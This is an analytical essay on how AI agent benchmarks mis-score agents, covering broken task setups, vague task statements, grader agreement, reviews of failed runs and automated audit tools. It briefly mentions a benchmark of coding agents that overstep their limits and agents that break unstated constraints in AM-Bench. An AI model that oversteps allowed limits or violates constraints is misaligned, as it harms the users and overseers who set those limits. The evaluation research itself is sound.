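Some failures that looked like agent errors came from the task setup. One task is to copy a screenshot to the cursor's position in a document. The setup program pressed the down key eight times to put the cursor on the ninth line, but this worked only if the word processor had finished loading. On a slow machine, the cursor could be somewhere else when the agent took over. An agent that then pasted the image at the cursor would fail, and an analyst would probably record a misplaced image. XLANG Lab changed the setup to wait for the file to open and moved its files off Google Drive,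 which sometimes blocked downloads. Similarly, *Web$hell* (2026) could use only 789 of WebArena Verified's 812 tasks because a copy of Wikipedia wasn't available for download.

XLANG Lab reran many agents on the repaired tasks, and the best one, CoACT-1, scored 60.76% in July 2025. The results don't include a paired run of each agent on the old tasks, so they don show how much the repairs changed scores. XLANG Lab also compares 60.76% with a human score of about 72% and concludes that CoACT-1 has reached 84.4% of human ability. But the human score comes from the original study, before the repairs. If the defects also lowered that score, people would score higher on the repaired tasks, and CoACT-1 would be below 84.4% of human ability.

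### Live websites and lenient graders

WebVoyager has 643 tasks on 15 live websites, including Amazon and Google Flights. The sites change often, so stored answers soon go out of date, and people or language models usually judge the runs instead. When a task is vague, a judge who is unsure what the user wanted may accept too much, whereas a fixed answer key rejects reasonable readings that its writer didn't foresee. For example, if the task is to search for the latest preprints on quantum computing, some judges will pass an agent that merely runs the search, and others will expect it to present a paper.

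For *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026), two people independently audited every task. More than 75 tasks contained fixed dates, many of which had passed. Others depended on the time of day, such as a search for locksmiths that are "open now". Most tasks didn't require the agent to stay on the site where it started, so an agent that got stuck could use a search engine instead. One task told the agent to "book" a hotel near the Louvre when the writer only wanted it to find one.

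The repaired version of the hotel task names the website, replaces "book" with "find", and fills in future dates when somebody runs the benchmark. It still asks for a "highly-rated" hotel, although Akkil and colleagues criticize similar phrases elsewhere as open to interpretation. They handle these phrases partly with written guidelines that tell graders what counts as success.

With these guidelines, two graders agreed 95.9% of the time. If this refers to pass or fail verdicts, and about 69% of runs passed, the graders would agree 57% of the time by chance. Correcting for chance turns 95.9% into about 0.90. The same correction gives OpenAI's annotators 0.24 for statements and 0.41 for tests. The comparison favors the new benchmark, because judging whether a run succeeded is easier than judging whether a task is fair.

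High agreement among graders also doesn't show that the agent has enough information. Suppose the guidelines defined "highly-rated" as 8 out of 10 or above. The graders would all fail an agent that chose a hotel rated 7.9, but the task would still be underspecified because the agent never saw the threshold.

OpenAI had reported a success rate of 87% on WebVoyager for Operator, its web agent. On the repaired benchmark of 535 tasks, Operator scored 68.6%, ranging from 35% on Booking.com to 100% on Apple's site. Repairs to the other benchmarks mostly raised scores. The fall of 18 points here does not by itself show that WebVoyager's vague tasks had inflated the earlier score, because Akkil and colleagues also changed the difficulty. They considered about 15% of the original tasks too easy, since an agent could answer them from memory or with a simple search, and removed tasks of this kind. About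 10% of the new benchmark consists of more demanding tasks.

By a rough calculation, if Operator had passed all the easy tasks, removing them would lower its score from 87% to about 85%. If it also failed all the demanding tasks, it would score about 76%. That leaves at least 7 or 8 points unexplained, while the standard error for a score on 535 tasks is about 2 points. Stricter grading and the rule against leaving the named site may account for much of the remaining gap. OpenAI's own choices may too, because it had dropped an unknown number of tasks and didn't disclose how it graded the others.

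Other developers made choices that favored their agents. Browser Use, which reported 89%, removed 55 tasks as "impossible", though Akkil and colleagues consider many of them difficult but possible. Counting all 55 as failures would reduce the score to 81%. Browser Use also had people recheck only the runs that its automatic grader had failed or couldn't decide, so corrections could never lower the score. Skyvern changed a request for a five-star cookie recipe to a request for one with at least 4.5 stars. The original wording was already clear, so the change only made the task easier.

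## Experiments that change how much the task statement says

Experiments can measure how the amount of detail in a task statement affects an agent's score, whereas audits depend on reviewers' opinions of whether the statement says enough, and reviewers often disagree. Researchers run the same model on the same tasks with the same hidden tests, and change only how much the statement says. If the score falls by more than chance would explain when text is removed, the missing text caused the drop.

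An experiment that removes text from task statements can't show how many existing tasks are defective, because the researchers create the gaps themselves. It also mixes two effects. The removed text may have contained a detail that the tests require and the agent can't find out, in which case correct solutions fail. Or it may have saved the agent work, such as finding the right file, that a better agent would have done without help.

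### What agents recover by asking

For *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4o to summarize the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified so abstractly that an agent could not solve them from the summaries. The summaries kept about 18% of the original words. One says that a method fails on byte input in Python 3, while a similar method accepts both text and bytes. It leaves out the name of the failing method, `Header.fromstring`.

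Each model worked under three conditions. With full information, it got the original issue and the developers' discussion of it. In the hidden condition, it got only the summary. In the interactive condition, it got the summary and could question a simulated user, played by GPT-4o, who had the original issue, the discussion and a list of the files to change. The prompt said that some details were hidden and that the agent had to ask the user for them, in at most three exchanges.

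All six models solved significantly more issues when they could ask than with the summary alone, and significantly more again with full information. The largest relative gain from asking was 74%, which would take a model from 23% to 40%, for example. The solve rates below come from combining figures that the paper reports separately for runs in which the agent did and did not learn which files to change:

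| | Solve rate with a user to ask | As a share of the full-information rate | Implied full-information rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.6% | 89% | 69% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 54.9% | not stated | – |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 39.9% | about 80% | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 27.8% | about 80% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 7.3% | 59% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.9% | 54% | 9% |

Elsewhere the paper gives 41.8% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 46% for Qwen 3 Coder. The higher figures look more plausible, because 41.8% would put Sonnet 4 barely ahead of its predecessor. These two models also had up to 100 turns per task, while the others had up to 30, so the models are hard to compare.

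The developers' discussion makes the effect of shortening the issue look larger than it is. An agent in an ordinary SWE-bench run doesn't see that discussion, which may contain a detail that an overly strict test requires. Part of the gap between the hidden and full conditions therefore comes from information that the issue never contained.

*Ask or Assume* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another vague version of SWE-bench Verified. A single agent solved 61.2% of the tasks. Having a separate agent detect missing information raised the rate to 69.4%, much closer to what agents achieve with complete instructions. Both setups used the same model, so the single agent must have failed some tasks because of how it handled missing information, not because it couldn't write the code.

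Asking makes an even bigger difference when an agent has to build something new. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, based 100 tasks on freelance jobs from Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent gets an incomplete request and may put any number of questions to a simulated client, who has the complete requirements. It then builds the software without further help. Li and colleagues ran two models under three conditions:

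| | No client to ask | Client to ask | Complete requirements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Luna failed 94 of the 100 tasks without a client but only 25 with complete requirements, so missing information accounts for about 69 of the 94 failures. An analyst who saw only the 94 failed runs could easily have blamed Luna's programming ability.

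When Luna could question the client, it failed 51 tasks, still 26 more than with complete requirements. Much of that difference is Luna's fault, because the client would have answered its questions, though some may come from requirements that Luna had no reason to suspect and so couldn't ask about.

Li and colleagues also tested whether agents had understood the client's answers. After the conversation, one copy of the agent built the software while another answered questions about what the client wanted. Across nine models, agents answered incorrectly on 2.8% to 6.4% of the initially hidden requirements that the client had fully explained. These look like misinterpretations. For 6.1% to 7.8% of all requirements, the agent described the requirement correctly but its software failed the corresponding test, which suggests an execution error.

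The labels are rough, because the two copies of the agent could interpret the same conversation differently. Depending on the model, one copy's software passed the tests for 34% to 68% of the requirements that the other copy had described incorrectly. The design still gives evidence about both kinds of error without requiring anyone to interpret a log.

### Which missing details matter

When Deng and colleagues removed the requirements and interface descriptions from SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.1's score fell from 22.7% to 8.2%, a loss of about two-thirds. GPT-5's score fell by a similar proportion. Deng and colleagues attribute the drops to the tests, which accept only a narrow set of solutions, while agents write more varied ones without the extra text.

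This is probably a large part of the explanation, but the paper doesn't report inspecting the rejected solutions. Some of the requirements had also told the agent which files to change, so without them agents lost that help as well as information that only the developers had. The paper says that agents should be able to solve the tasks from the problem statement alone, but their solutions rarely passed the tests.

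Scores fell much less when researchers made issues resemble what users type. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the opening messages of 718 real sessions with coding agents. In 88% of them, the user stated only the problem, sometimes with minor additions such as a link or a date. Only 7% of the problem statements in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro were that sparse. Kim and colleagues then rewrote 381 benchmark tasks to match the real messages and ran seven models on both versions. The average score fell from 46.8% to 40.4%.

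They also tested four of the models on versions with different details removed. For bug fixes, removing the reproduction steps, the description of the user's environment and the minor additions lowered scores by 1.8 points in total. Removing the description of the desired behavior lowered them by another 8.0. For feature requests, removing the user's reason for wanting the feature lowered scores by 3.4 points on average, although the effect was statistically clear for only one model. Switching from formal to casual language made no consistent difference.

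The desired behavior matters most, probably because the hidden tests check for it. If a user writes only that the server crashes on empty input, an agent could stop the crash by returning an empty result or by raising a clear error, but the tests may accept only one of these. The repository shows which behavior is expected in some tasks but not in others. The 8-point loss therefore probably includes both agent errors and false failures, and the scores don't show how much comes from each.

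*SWE-bench Science* (2026), a benchmark of 119 tasks in scientific software, compared tasks with and without explicit scientific guidance. The guidance could raise average scores, but it didn't necessarily increase the number of fully correct repairs.

The size of the loss depends heavily on what the researchers take away:

| What the agent no longer has | Share of successes lost |
| --- | --- |
| The details that users usually leave out (*RealSWE*) | about 14% |
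| Requirements and interfaces (SWE-Bench Pro) | 64–68% |
| Everything beyond the client's first request and the supplied files (*SWE-Clar*) | 92–93% |

The experiments used different models and tasks, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. But the large losses came when agents had to guess interface details that the tests depend on. In *SWE-Clar*, for instance, the agent normally asks the client how to start the program and what form its input and output should take. Without those answers, otherwise good software may fail every test.

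### Whether agents notice that something is missing

An agent that can ask must first realize that it should. Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave models either a full issue or a summary, and counted how often they asked questions about the summaries but not about the full issues. Always asking or never asking would give an accuracy of 50%. The prompts encouraged questions to different degrees:

| Accuracy | Neutral prompt | Moderate encouragement | Strong encouragement |
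| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 74% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% | 84% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 69% | 57% | 51% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54% | 57% | 63% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 47% | 52% |

When strongly encouraged to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 asked them for about 82% of the summarized issues and only 3% of the full issues. Qwen 3 Coder never asked any, while Llama asked about nearly every issue of either kind when encouraged. If the prompt didn't mention questions, the models almost never asked any.

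The accuracy figures count every question about a full issue as unnecessary. But OpenAI later found defects in at least 82 of these 500 tasks. In one of them, pylint-4551, the hidden tests import a helper function whose name isn't in the issue, so asking for the name would have been sensible. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also counted only questions in the first three turns, so an agent that read the code for longer before asking would be marked as not noticing that information was missing.

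Agents have no reason to ask about some gaps in a task statement. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapted 48 command-line tasks, making the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or absent, and ran five models in four scaffolds. When the goal was unclear, the completion rate fell by 57.2 points. When the constraints were unclear, it fell by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that obeyed the constraints fell by 73.0 points.

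The full statement of one scheduling task prohibits access to certain information. Another version omits the prohibition, but the scoring program still enforces it. A careful agent might leave private records alone anyway, so some violations may show poor judgment, while others result only from the missing instruction.

If an agent asks a question in *AM-Bench*, nobody replies. Huang and colleagues instead estimate how well it would have done with an answer:

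J_clar = (1 − C) × J + C × F

Here C is 1 if the agent asked a question and 0 if it didn't, J is 1 if the original run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and F is the same agent's average success rate on the full version of the task. A run keeps its original result unless the agent asked a question, in which case it is scored as F. This assumes that the user would supply all the missing information.

By this estimate, answers to the agents' questions would fix much of the unfinished work but few of the runs that broke a constraint. That seems plausible, because an unclear goal can stop an agent from working, whereas a missing prohibition doesn't prevent it from carrying on. Agents' willingness to ask also varied more between scaffolds (the software around the model) than between models, so a failure to ask may be due more to the scaffold than to the model.

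### Whether a vague task is a fair test

Some researchers want benchmarks to include incomplete requests because real work does. *SpecBench* (2026) criticizes coding benchmarks for assuming a "perfect specification", and uses the requirements added to SWE-Bench Pro as an example. If working out what the user wants is part of the job, an agent that can't do it should lose points. But Deng and colleagues added those requirements because they worried that when an agent has nobody to ask and the tests accept only a few solutions, its score depends partly on how well it guesses.

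The results of *RealSWE* favor the first view. Agents kept about 86% of their successes when the statements became much sparser, so they can often work out what is missing. Some handled the sparser statements better than others, a difference that a benchmark with only complete statements would not show. MiMo V2.5 Pro ranked fourth of the seven models on the original statements and second on the realistic ones.

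But real requests are vague at the start of a conversation, and Kim and colleagues kept only the first message of each session. In the freelance projects behind *SWE-Clar*, clients often supplied missing requirements soon afterwards. Where requirements came up after the initial request, an average of 69% of them appeared in the first quarter of the recorded conversation. A benchmark that copies only the opening message reproduces the vagueness of real requests but omits the conversation that often clarifies them. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) tries to restore that conversation by turning 75 fully specified coding tasks into sessions with a simulated user.

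The steep losses in SWE-Bench Pro and *SWE-Clar* support the second view, as do some of the successes on vague tasks. One of the shortened SWE-bench issues concerned how to interpret two-digit years. Qwen 3 Coder recalled internet and operating-system standards for dates, assumed that the existing cutoff of 70 was the problem, and wrote a fix that passed. The model may have applied good engineering knowledge, made a lucky assumption or remembered the original fix. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suspect that such assumptions inflated its score on the shortened issues.

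Blame for a particular failure depends first on whether the agent could have found the missing detail or asked for it. It also depends on whether the agent knew it could ask, and whether it could do so without failing the task. A web-shopping experiment in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) removed words such as "black" and "leather" from half of the shopping requests, but showed the full request to any agent that asked and let it continue. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), which tests agents on running and maintaining software systems, records a request for clarification separately from a wrong action.

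If the agent could not have obtained the detail, the task can still be fair, provided that the scoring accepts every reasonable choice. An agent that fails under those rules has made its own mistake. Researchers can also estimate in advance which details an agent could work out. For *LHAW* (2026), they rated each removable part of a task for how critical it was and how easily an agent could guess it. Applied to cases from these experiments, the conditions give the following results:

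| Missing detail | Could the agent have obtained it? | Is the failure fairly the agent's? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The file to change in a shortened issue | Yes, by searching the repository | Yes |
| A requirement that the *SWE-Clar* client knows | Usually, by asking | Usually |
| An arbitrary function name in SWE-Bench Pro without the interface section | No | No |
| An unstated prohibition in *AM-Bench* | Only if common sense suggests it | Sometimes |
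| A goal that the agent asks about in *AM-Bench* | No, because nobody replies | No |

Running the same agent on the complete statement helps to apply these conditions. If the agent still fails every time, the missing detail wasn't the only obstacle, and the cause may be the agent's ability or a faulty answer key. If it passes consistently, the missing detail mattered, but someone still has to check whether the agent could have found it. The best way to check is to have a competent person attempt the task from the shorter statement, as engineers did when Scale AI repaired SWE-Bench Pro.

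## Reviews of individual failed runs

Even when an audit finds a task defective, reviewers still need to review each failed run to determine why the agent failed. In the `copy` task, for instance, a sensible repair fails, but so does code that crashes.

A reviewer of a failed run checks whether the agent did what the task statement asked, while a reviewer of the task checks whether someone could do that and still fail. One confirmed false failure is enough to show that a task is defective. But even a hundred runs that failed through the agents' own mistakes don't show that the task is sound, because those agents may not have got far enough for a defect to matter.

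The number of defective tasks can also be a poor guide to the number of false failures. *Benchmarks as Software* found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks (31%) in Terminal-Bench 2.0, but the scores of 19 agents rose by at most 12 points after the repairs. Agents had spent 28.8% of the tokens (pieces of text) in their failed runs on the changed tasks on work that proved solvable in the repaired version. Most of the failed work on these tasks would probably have failed on the repaired versions too, although a token-based figure gives long runs more weight than short ones.

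### 150 failed runs in browsers and on desktops

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 published runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. The benchmarks were WebArena, OSWorld, VisualWebArena (web tasks that depend on images), WorkArena (office tasks in ServiceNow's software) and AssistantBench (questions that an agent has to answer from the open web).

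Dong and colleagues gave each run one of four labels. A run is an agent failure if the agent didn't complete the task and a human grader would also reject the result. It is an evaluator false negative if the result satisfies the task but the scoring program rejected it. It is labeled a broken task if the request is impossible, the stored reference is out of date, or the environment stops the agent from finishing. Runs without enough evidence for a decision are labeled unclear. Dong and colleagues identified the type of agent error only in runs they had already labeled agent failures.

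| | Runs | Agent failure | Evaluator false negative | Broken task | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OSWorld | 57 | 47 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 16 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 122 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

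The last column adds the evaluator false negatives and the broken tasks. Only the 16 evaluator false negatives (10.7%) are false failures in the strict sense that the agent completed the task as stated. In one of them, a WebArena agent had to find the recommendations of a single book among the top ten posts in a books forum. It correctly listed all five, but the scoring program rejected the answer.

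On a broken task, the agent failed without a fair chance to succeed. One OSWorld task involves the computer's battery percentage, but the virtual machine had no battery data. The AssistantBench cases are more debatable. An agent looking for a place to eat got an error from DuckDuckGo and then a CAPTCHA from Google. A more resourceful agent might have found the answer without a search engine. If all five AssistantBench runs were the agents' fault, the overall share of wrong verdicts would fall from 15.3% to 12%.

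The labels also don't isolate underspecified tasks. If an agent followed one reasonable reading of a vague request and the scoring program accepted only another, a reviewer would probably label the run an evaluator false negative, as they would if a badly written string comparison had rejected a correct answer.

### What the quotas do to the percentages

Dong and colleagues filled a quota of 24 or 25 runs for each of the four web benchmarks and 60 for OSWorld. They set aside eight runs to calibrate their labeling rules, which left 150. The overall 15.3% depends on how many runs they took from each benchmark. Without WorkArena, for example, it would be 18.3%.

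They also alternated between agents when drawing the web runs, so a weak agent contributed about as many failures as a strong one. But the share of wrong verdicts depends on how good the agent is. Suppose 10 of a benchmark's 100 tasks are impossible. Those 10 make up 12.5% of the failures of an agent that fails 80 tasks, and 33% for an agent that fails 30. The share for a strong agent is therefore probably above the average in this sample.

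The results for single benchmarks are very uncertain. WebArena had five wrong verdicts in 23 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of 10% to 42%. WorkArena had none in 24 runs, which is compatible with a rate of up to 14%. For all 150 runs, Dong and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 10.4% to 22.0%.

The 21.7% for WebArena is far below the 58.5% that *WebChoreArena* found to be defective among tasks that three agents had all failed. The figures are compatible because *WebChoreArena* looked only at these unsolved tasks, where defects are concentrated, and it judged the tasks, so a defective one counted even if every agent had also made a mistake.

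Dong and colleagues didn't check any passing runs, so their audit can't show whether the benchmarks score agents too low overall. If an agent passes 400 of 1,000 runs and 15.3% of its 600 failures are wrong verdicts, up to 92 of those failures should have been passes. If 23% of its 400 passes were also wrong, the two errors would cancel out and its score would be about right, but every table of why it failed would still include the 92 wrongly failed runs.

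### How closely the labelers agreed

Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, labeled all 150 runs without seeing each other's answers. Two groups of people then separately labeled 104 of the runs: all 74 on which the models had disagreed about the verdict or the type of agent error, and 30 on which they had agreed. Only the models labeled the other 46 runs.

Dong and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which uses the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, gives the formula:

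κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is the share of cases on which the labelers agree, and P_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each labeler uses each label. The two models agreed on 92.7% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.71. That implies a P_e of about 75%, which is high because most of the labels are "agent failure". When one label is this common, a few disagreements lower kappa a lot. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, some kappas fell to zero or below, largely because the behaviors being labeled were rare.

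| | Runs | Same verdict | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The two models | 150 | 92.7% | 0.71 |
| The two human groups | 104 | 85.6% | 0.59 |
| One model and one human group | 104 | 76.0–81.7% | 0.19–0.32 |

Dong and colleagues warn that the 104 runs were chosen to include every disagreement between the models, so agreement on them should be lower than usual. That explains only part of the gap between the models and people, because the models gave different verdicts on only about 11 runs, while each model differed from each human group on 19 to 25. In the other 63 disagreements between the models, they differed only on what kind of error the agent had made. The models evidently agree on some verdicts that people reject, and nobody checked for these in the 46 runs that only the models labeled.

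In the same 104 runs, Claude Sonnet found 8 wrong verdicts, GPT-5.5 and one human group found 14 each, and the other human group found 21. The estimated share of wrong verdicts ranges from 7.7% to 20.2% depending on who reviews the runs. The confidence interval around 15.3% accounts only for sampling error, not for this disagreement between reviewers.

Verdicts also depend on what the reviewer can see. When Dong and colleagues gave the models only the written log, without screenshots, GPT-5.5 changed 12 verdicts and Claude Sonnet changed 13. The number of evaluator false negatives they detected fell from 14 to 8 for GPT-5.5 and from 10 to 6 for Claude Sonnet. A log of an agent's reasoning and clicks shows what the agent was trying to do, but often only the screenshot shows whether it worked. Analysts who classify failures from text logs will therefore blame the agent for some runs in which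 it completed the task.

### Failed coding runs

Reviewers agreed much more closely on failed coding runs. *Verifying the Verifiers*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper by Hu, Shukla and Huang, presents a taxonomy that separates failures caused by the agent's limitations from those caused by defects in the task. Task defects include ambiguous specifications, broken environments and flaky tests, which can pass or fail on the same code. Human annotators who applied the taxonomy to a software engineering benchmark reached a kappa of 0.929. Another version of the paper, covering 158 cases from two benchmarks, reports a kappa above 0.84 and a significant difference in the rate of task defects between the two benchmarks.

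The OpenAI annotators who screened SWE-bench agreed far less. One of many differences between the studies is that those annotators had to imagine every reasonable solution, while a reviewer of a failed run has to explain how one solution led to one error message.

Hu and colleagues then built AutoTriage, which uses a language model to investigate a failed run and decide why it failed. They tested three models, each at three levels of access. At the lowest level, the model got only text. At the next, it could look through the files as an agent but not change or run anything. At the highest, it had a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment where it could run code and repeat the tests. The best combination, GPT-5.2 Codex with a sandbox, reached a kappa of 0.833 against the human labels.

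The paper describes AutoTriage's score of 0.833 as 90% of human agreement, which was 0.929. The 90% is the ratio of those two scores, not the share of cases in which AutoTriage gives the right verdict. Access to the sandbox helped some models more than others.

### What running the code adds

Running code lets a reviewer test an explanation that the transcript only suggests. In pylint-4551, for instance, an agent that gives its helper function the wrong name gets an import error, and the transcript doesn't show whether its logic was correct. A reviewer with a sandbox can rename the function and rerun the tests. If they pass, the name was the only obstacle and the failure was false; if not, the agent may also have made a mistake. Running the reference solution 20 times will often expose a flaky test that a reviewer would miss in a single log.

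Some causes of failure don't appear in the transcript. For example, the agent's edit can clash with changes the hidden tests make to the same repository, which looks like an ordinary failure in the transcript. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026), which studies how agents' supporting software can improve itself, records what the scoring program did at each stage and which stages never ran. This record can reveal such clashes, which Scale AI's engineers also found on SWE-Bench Pro.

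*Veritas* also builds solutions and runs them through the official scoring programs. In Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional computer work, it audited 82 tasks and confirmed this way that 27 accept a wrong result or reject a correct one. In DeepSWE, 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to the reference solution even with one block of changes removed. Some of those blocks may not have been needed, but a test suite that can't detect a missing piece of the fix will probably pass incomplete work by agents too. *Veritas* found more scoring programs that were too lenient than too strict, which is a reason to check the passes that Dong and colleagues left out.

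Reviewers can also rerun part of the agent's work. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) replays the opening steps of a failed run and lets an agent continue from there, to find where success became unlikely. This works only on tasks the agent sometimes solves. Of 150 tasks, the agent solved 77 in all eight attempts and 28 in none, and only 21 fell in the range where a failed run was informative. On the 28 tasks it never solved, which are the most likely to be defective, every continuation fails whether the agent is incapable or the answer key is wrong. Replay also failed for about a quarter of the runs because programs printed different output each time.

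*AgentHorizon* (2026) tested judges that decide whether long computer-use runs succeeded, and found that letting them go back over screenshots and actions wasn't enough to make them accurate. In one control, the model Qwen 3.6 27B judged runs without being told the task. It called 98.9% of them successful, so it seems that a run only had to look competent to pass.

### Automated audits that compare the parts of a task

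Reviewing runs one by one is slow, and a defect in a task can be visible before any agent attempts it. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchGuard, which gives a language model the task statement, reference solution, scoring script and environment configuration, and has it look for contradictions between them. The model first works out the required output from the task statement, then checks the other parts against it and merges findings that a single fix would resolve. It also estimates the probability that each defect is real, and BenchGuard discards findings with an estimate below 0.3.

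Tu and colleagues ran it on ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that nine subject experts helped validate. The benchmark's developers confirmed 12 defects. In one task, the statement names the file `ecg_1000hz.csv`, while the reference solution reads `bio_eventrelated_100hz.csv`. In another, the agent has to list drugs as SMILES strings, a notation for chemical structures, but the scoring script searches for names such as "Foscarnet", so an agent that follows the instruction exactly can't pass.

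BenchGuard helped find the 12 defects, so they can't show how many it missed. BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, allows a better test because experts had independently reviewed 50 of its tasks and revised 17. Tu and colleagues broke these revisions down into 24 issues. Together, five models exactly matched 20 of them (83.3%). Auditing all 50 tasks with the five models cost less than $15.

Claude Opus 4.6 alone did less well, exactly matching 54.2% of the issues. Only 38.7% of its findings on BIXBench corresponded exactly to something the experts had changed. Some of the remaining findings may be real defects that the experts overlooked. Tu and colleagues present them all as leads for an expert to check.

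When the models were also given agents' programs and test results, Claude Opus 4.6 found 11 of the 12 known defects in ScienceAgentBench (91.7%), up from 10 (83.3%). Results on BIXBench were mixed.

### Separating agent errors from task issues

In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) audited 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks with an agent that opens files and runs commands. The auditor, Claude Opus 4.7, sees only the task in static mode. In trajectory mode, it also reads recorded runs and their test output.

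Before reporting anything, the auditor has to ask whether a competent developer who had read only the prompt could reliably write a passing solution. The rubric classifies a failure as the agent's if the agent misread a clear requirement, introduced an unrelated bug, wasted time on an inefficient strategy or didn't know a standard technique. The task is at fault if the necessary information isn't in the prompt, the supplied files or ordinary knowledge of the field. It is also at fault if two competent developers could reasonably disagree about what the request means and the tests accept only one reading.

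Under the rubric, an auditor who is unsure about a task can imagine five competent developers who get the prompt but not the tests. If the tests would reject most of their solutions, the task has a defect. This standard is useful, but the rubric is unclear about whether the developers may explore the repository. One part lets them use the supplied files, while another mentions only the prompt. An auditor who takes the second wording literally will flag too many tasks.

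The rubric also counts missing information as a task issue "regardless of whether the agent's implementation was also flawed". That is the right rule for judging a task, since an unfair test is still unfair when one agent's code crashes. But it means the auditor's findings can't establish whether the task or the agent caused a particular run to fail.

### What the audit found, and how much of it experts confirmed

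Static audits found a major issue in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%. A major issue means that even an expert could not make up for the missing or misleading information, or that the tests check for the wrong thing. A minor issue is a gap that a competent developer could close with some work, for example by looking through the project's history. Many tasks with only minor issues are fair if the standard is what a competent person can find out.

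The 25.7% includes many benchmarks that don't test agents, such as medical question sets. The rate was 20.6% for agent and tool-use benchmarks and 14.1% for coding. Several of the benchmarks have also had other audits:

| | Major issue | Only minor issues | Together | Share defective in other audits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.2% | 7.2% | 11.4% | at least 16.4% (OpenAI) |
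| SWE-Bench Pro | 11.6% | 19.4% | 31.1% | 27.4% and 34.1% (OpenAI) |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 5.6% | 21.3% | 27.0% | 31% (*Benchmarks as Software*) |
| OSWorld-Verified | 16.3% | 20.3% | 36.6% | – |

On the three coding benchmarks, the static auditor found major issues in fewer than half as many tasks as the other audits flagged. Its totals are closer to theirs when minor issues are included, though the audits may not have flagged the same tasks. Some of the disagreement is therefore about which gaps an agent should fill and which it can't. The static auditor still found a major issue in about one in six OSWorld-Verified tasks, even though XLANG Lab had already repaired the benchmark.

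Wang and colleagues had people check samples of the findings:

| Findings | Number checked | Confirmed | Confirmed at least in part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Major, static mode, 12 benchmarks | 56 | 73% | 91% |
| Minor, static mode, 12 benchmarks | 30 | 63% | 83% |
| Major, trajectory mode, SWE-bench Verified | 25 | 92% | 96% |

If the same shares held across all 168 benchmarks, about 19% to 23% of tasks would have a real major issue, instead of 25.7%. This correction is rough because the sample came from 12 well-known benchmarks, and because a flagged task has 1.6 major findings on average, so it may be defective even if one of them is wrong. The correction also leaves out defects the auditor missed.

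Repairs to Terminal-Bench 2 give some idea of how many issues the trajectory audit misses. The maintainers had fixed 21 issues that could mislead an agent. The audit, using Claude Opus 4.6, identified 14 of them exactly and three more in part. It also reported problems in 11 tasks that the maintainers hadn't changed. Wang and colleagues checked 11 findings from seven of these tasks and confirmed eight. In SWE-bench Verified, the audit flagged both tasks that OpenAI had publicly described as unfair, pylint-4551 and sympy-18199. The audit didn't search the web, but the model could have read about these well-known tasks during training.

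On eight benchmarks, the share of tasks found to have a major issue was about 8.5 percentage points higher in trajectory mode, which reads the runs, than in static mode, which reads only the task files. On average, static mode had identified 53% of the major issues that trajectory mode found. Wang and colleagues regard this as substantial overlap, but an audit of the task files alone would have missed or underrated nearly half of those issues.

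A static audit costs about $0.60 per task, or $200 to $400 for a benchmark of 500 tasks. BenchGuard is cheaper, at about $0.30 per task for five models, because each model makes a single call instead of investigating in several steps. Both are cheap enough to run on a whole benchmark before release, but the human checks remain the expensive part.

### Reviewers who already know the answer

Tu and colleagues attribute many defects to the "curse of knowledge". Someone who has written a solution finds it hard to imagine not knowing the choices it contains, and so leaves them out of the task statement. A reviewer who has read the reference solution runs the same risk, as OpenAI's annotators did in 2024, and may find a name like `get_annotation` natural.

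Both automated audits show the reference solution to the model, because they couldn't find contradictions without it. To limit the solution's influence on the model's judgment, Wang and colleagues require the auditor to report any prompt that allows several reasonable readings when the tests accept only one, even if the reference solution makes the intended reading obvious. BenchGuard likewise has the model record a problem under the task statement when either the statement or the reference solution could be at fault. Tu and colleagues justify this rule by noting that unwritten assumptions are usually missing from the statement. The share of problems that BenchGuard attributes to statements therefore partly reflects the rule.

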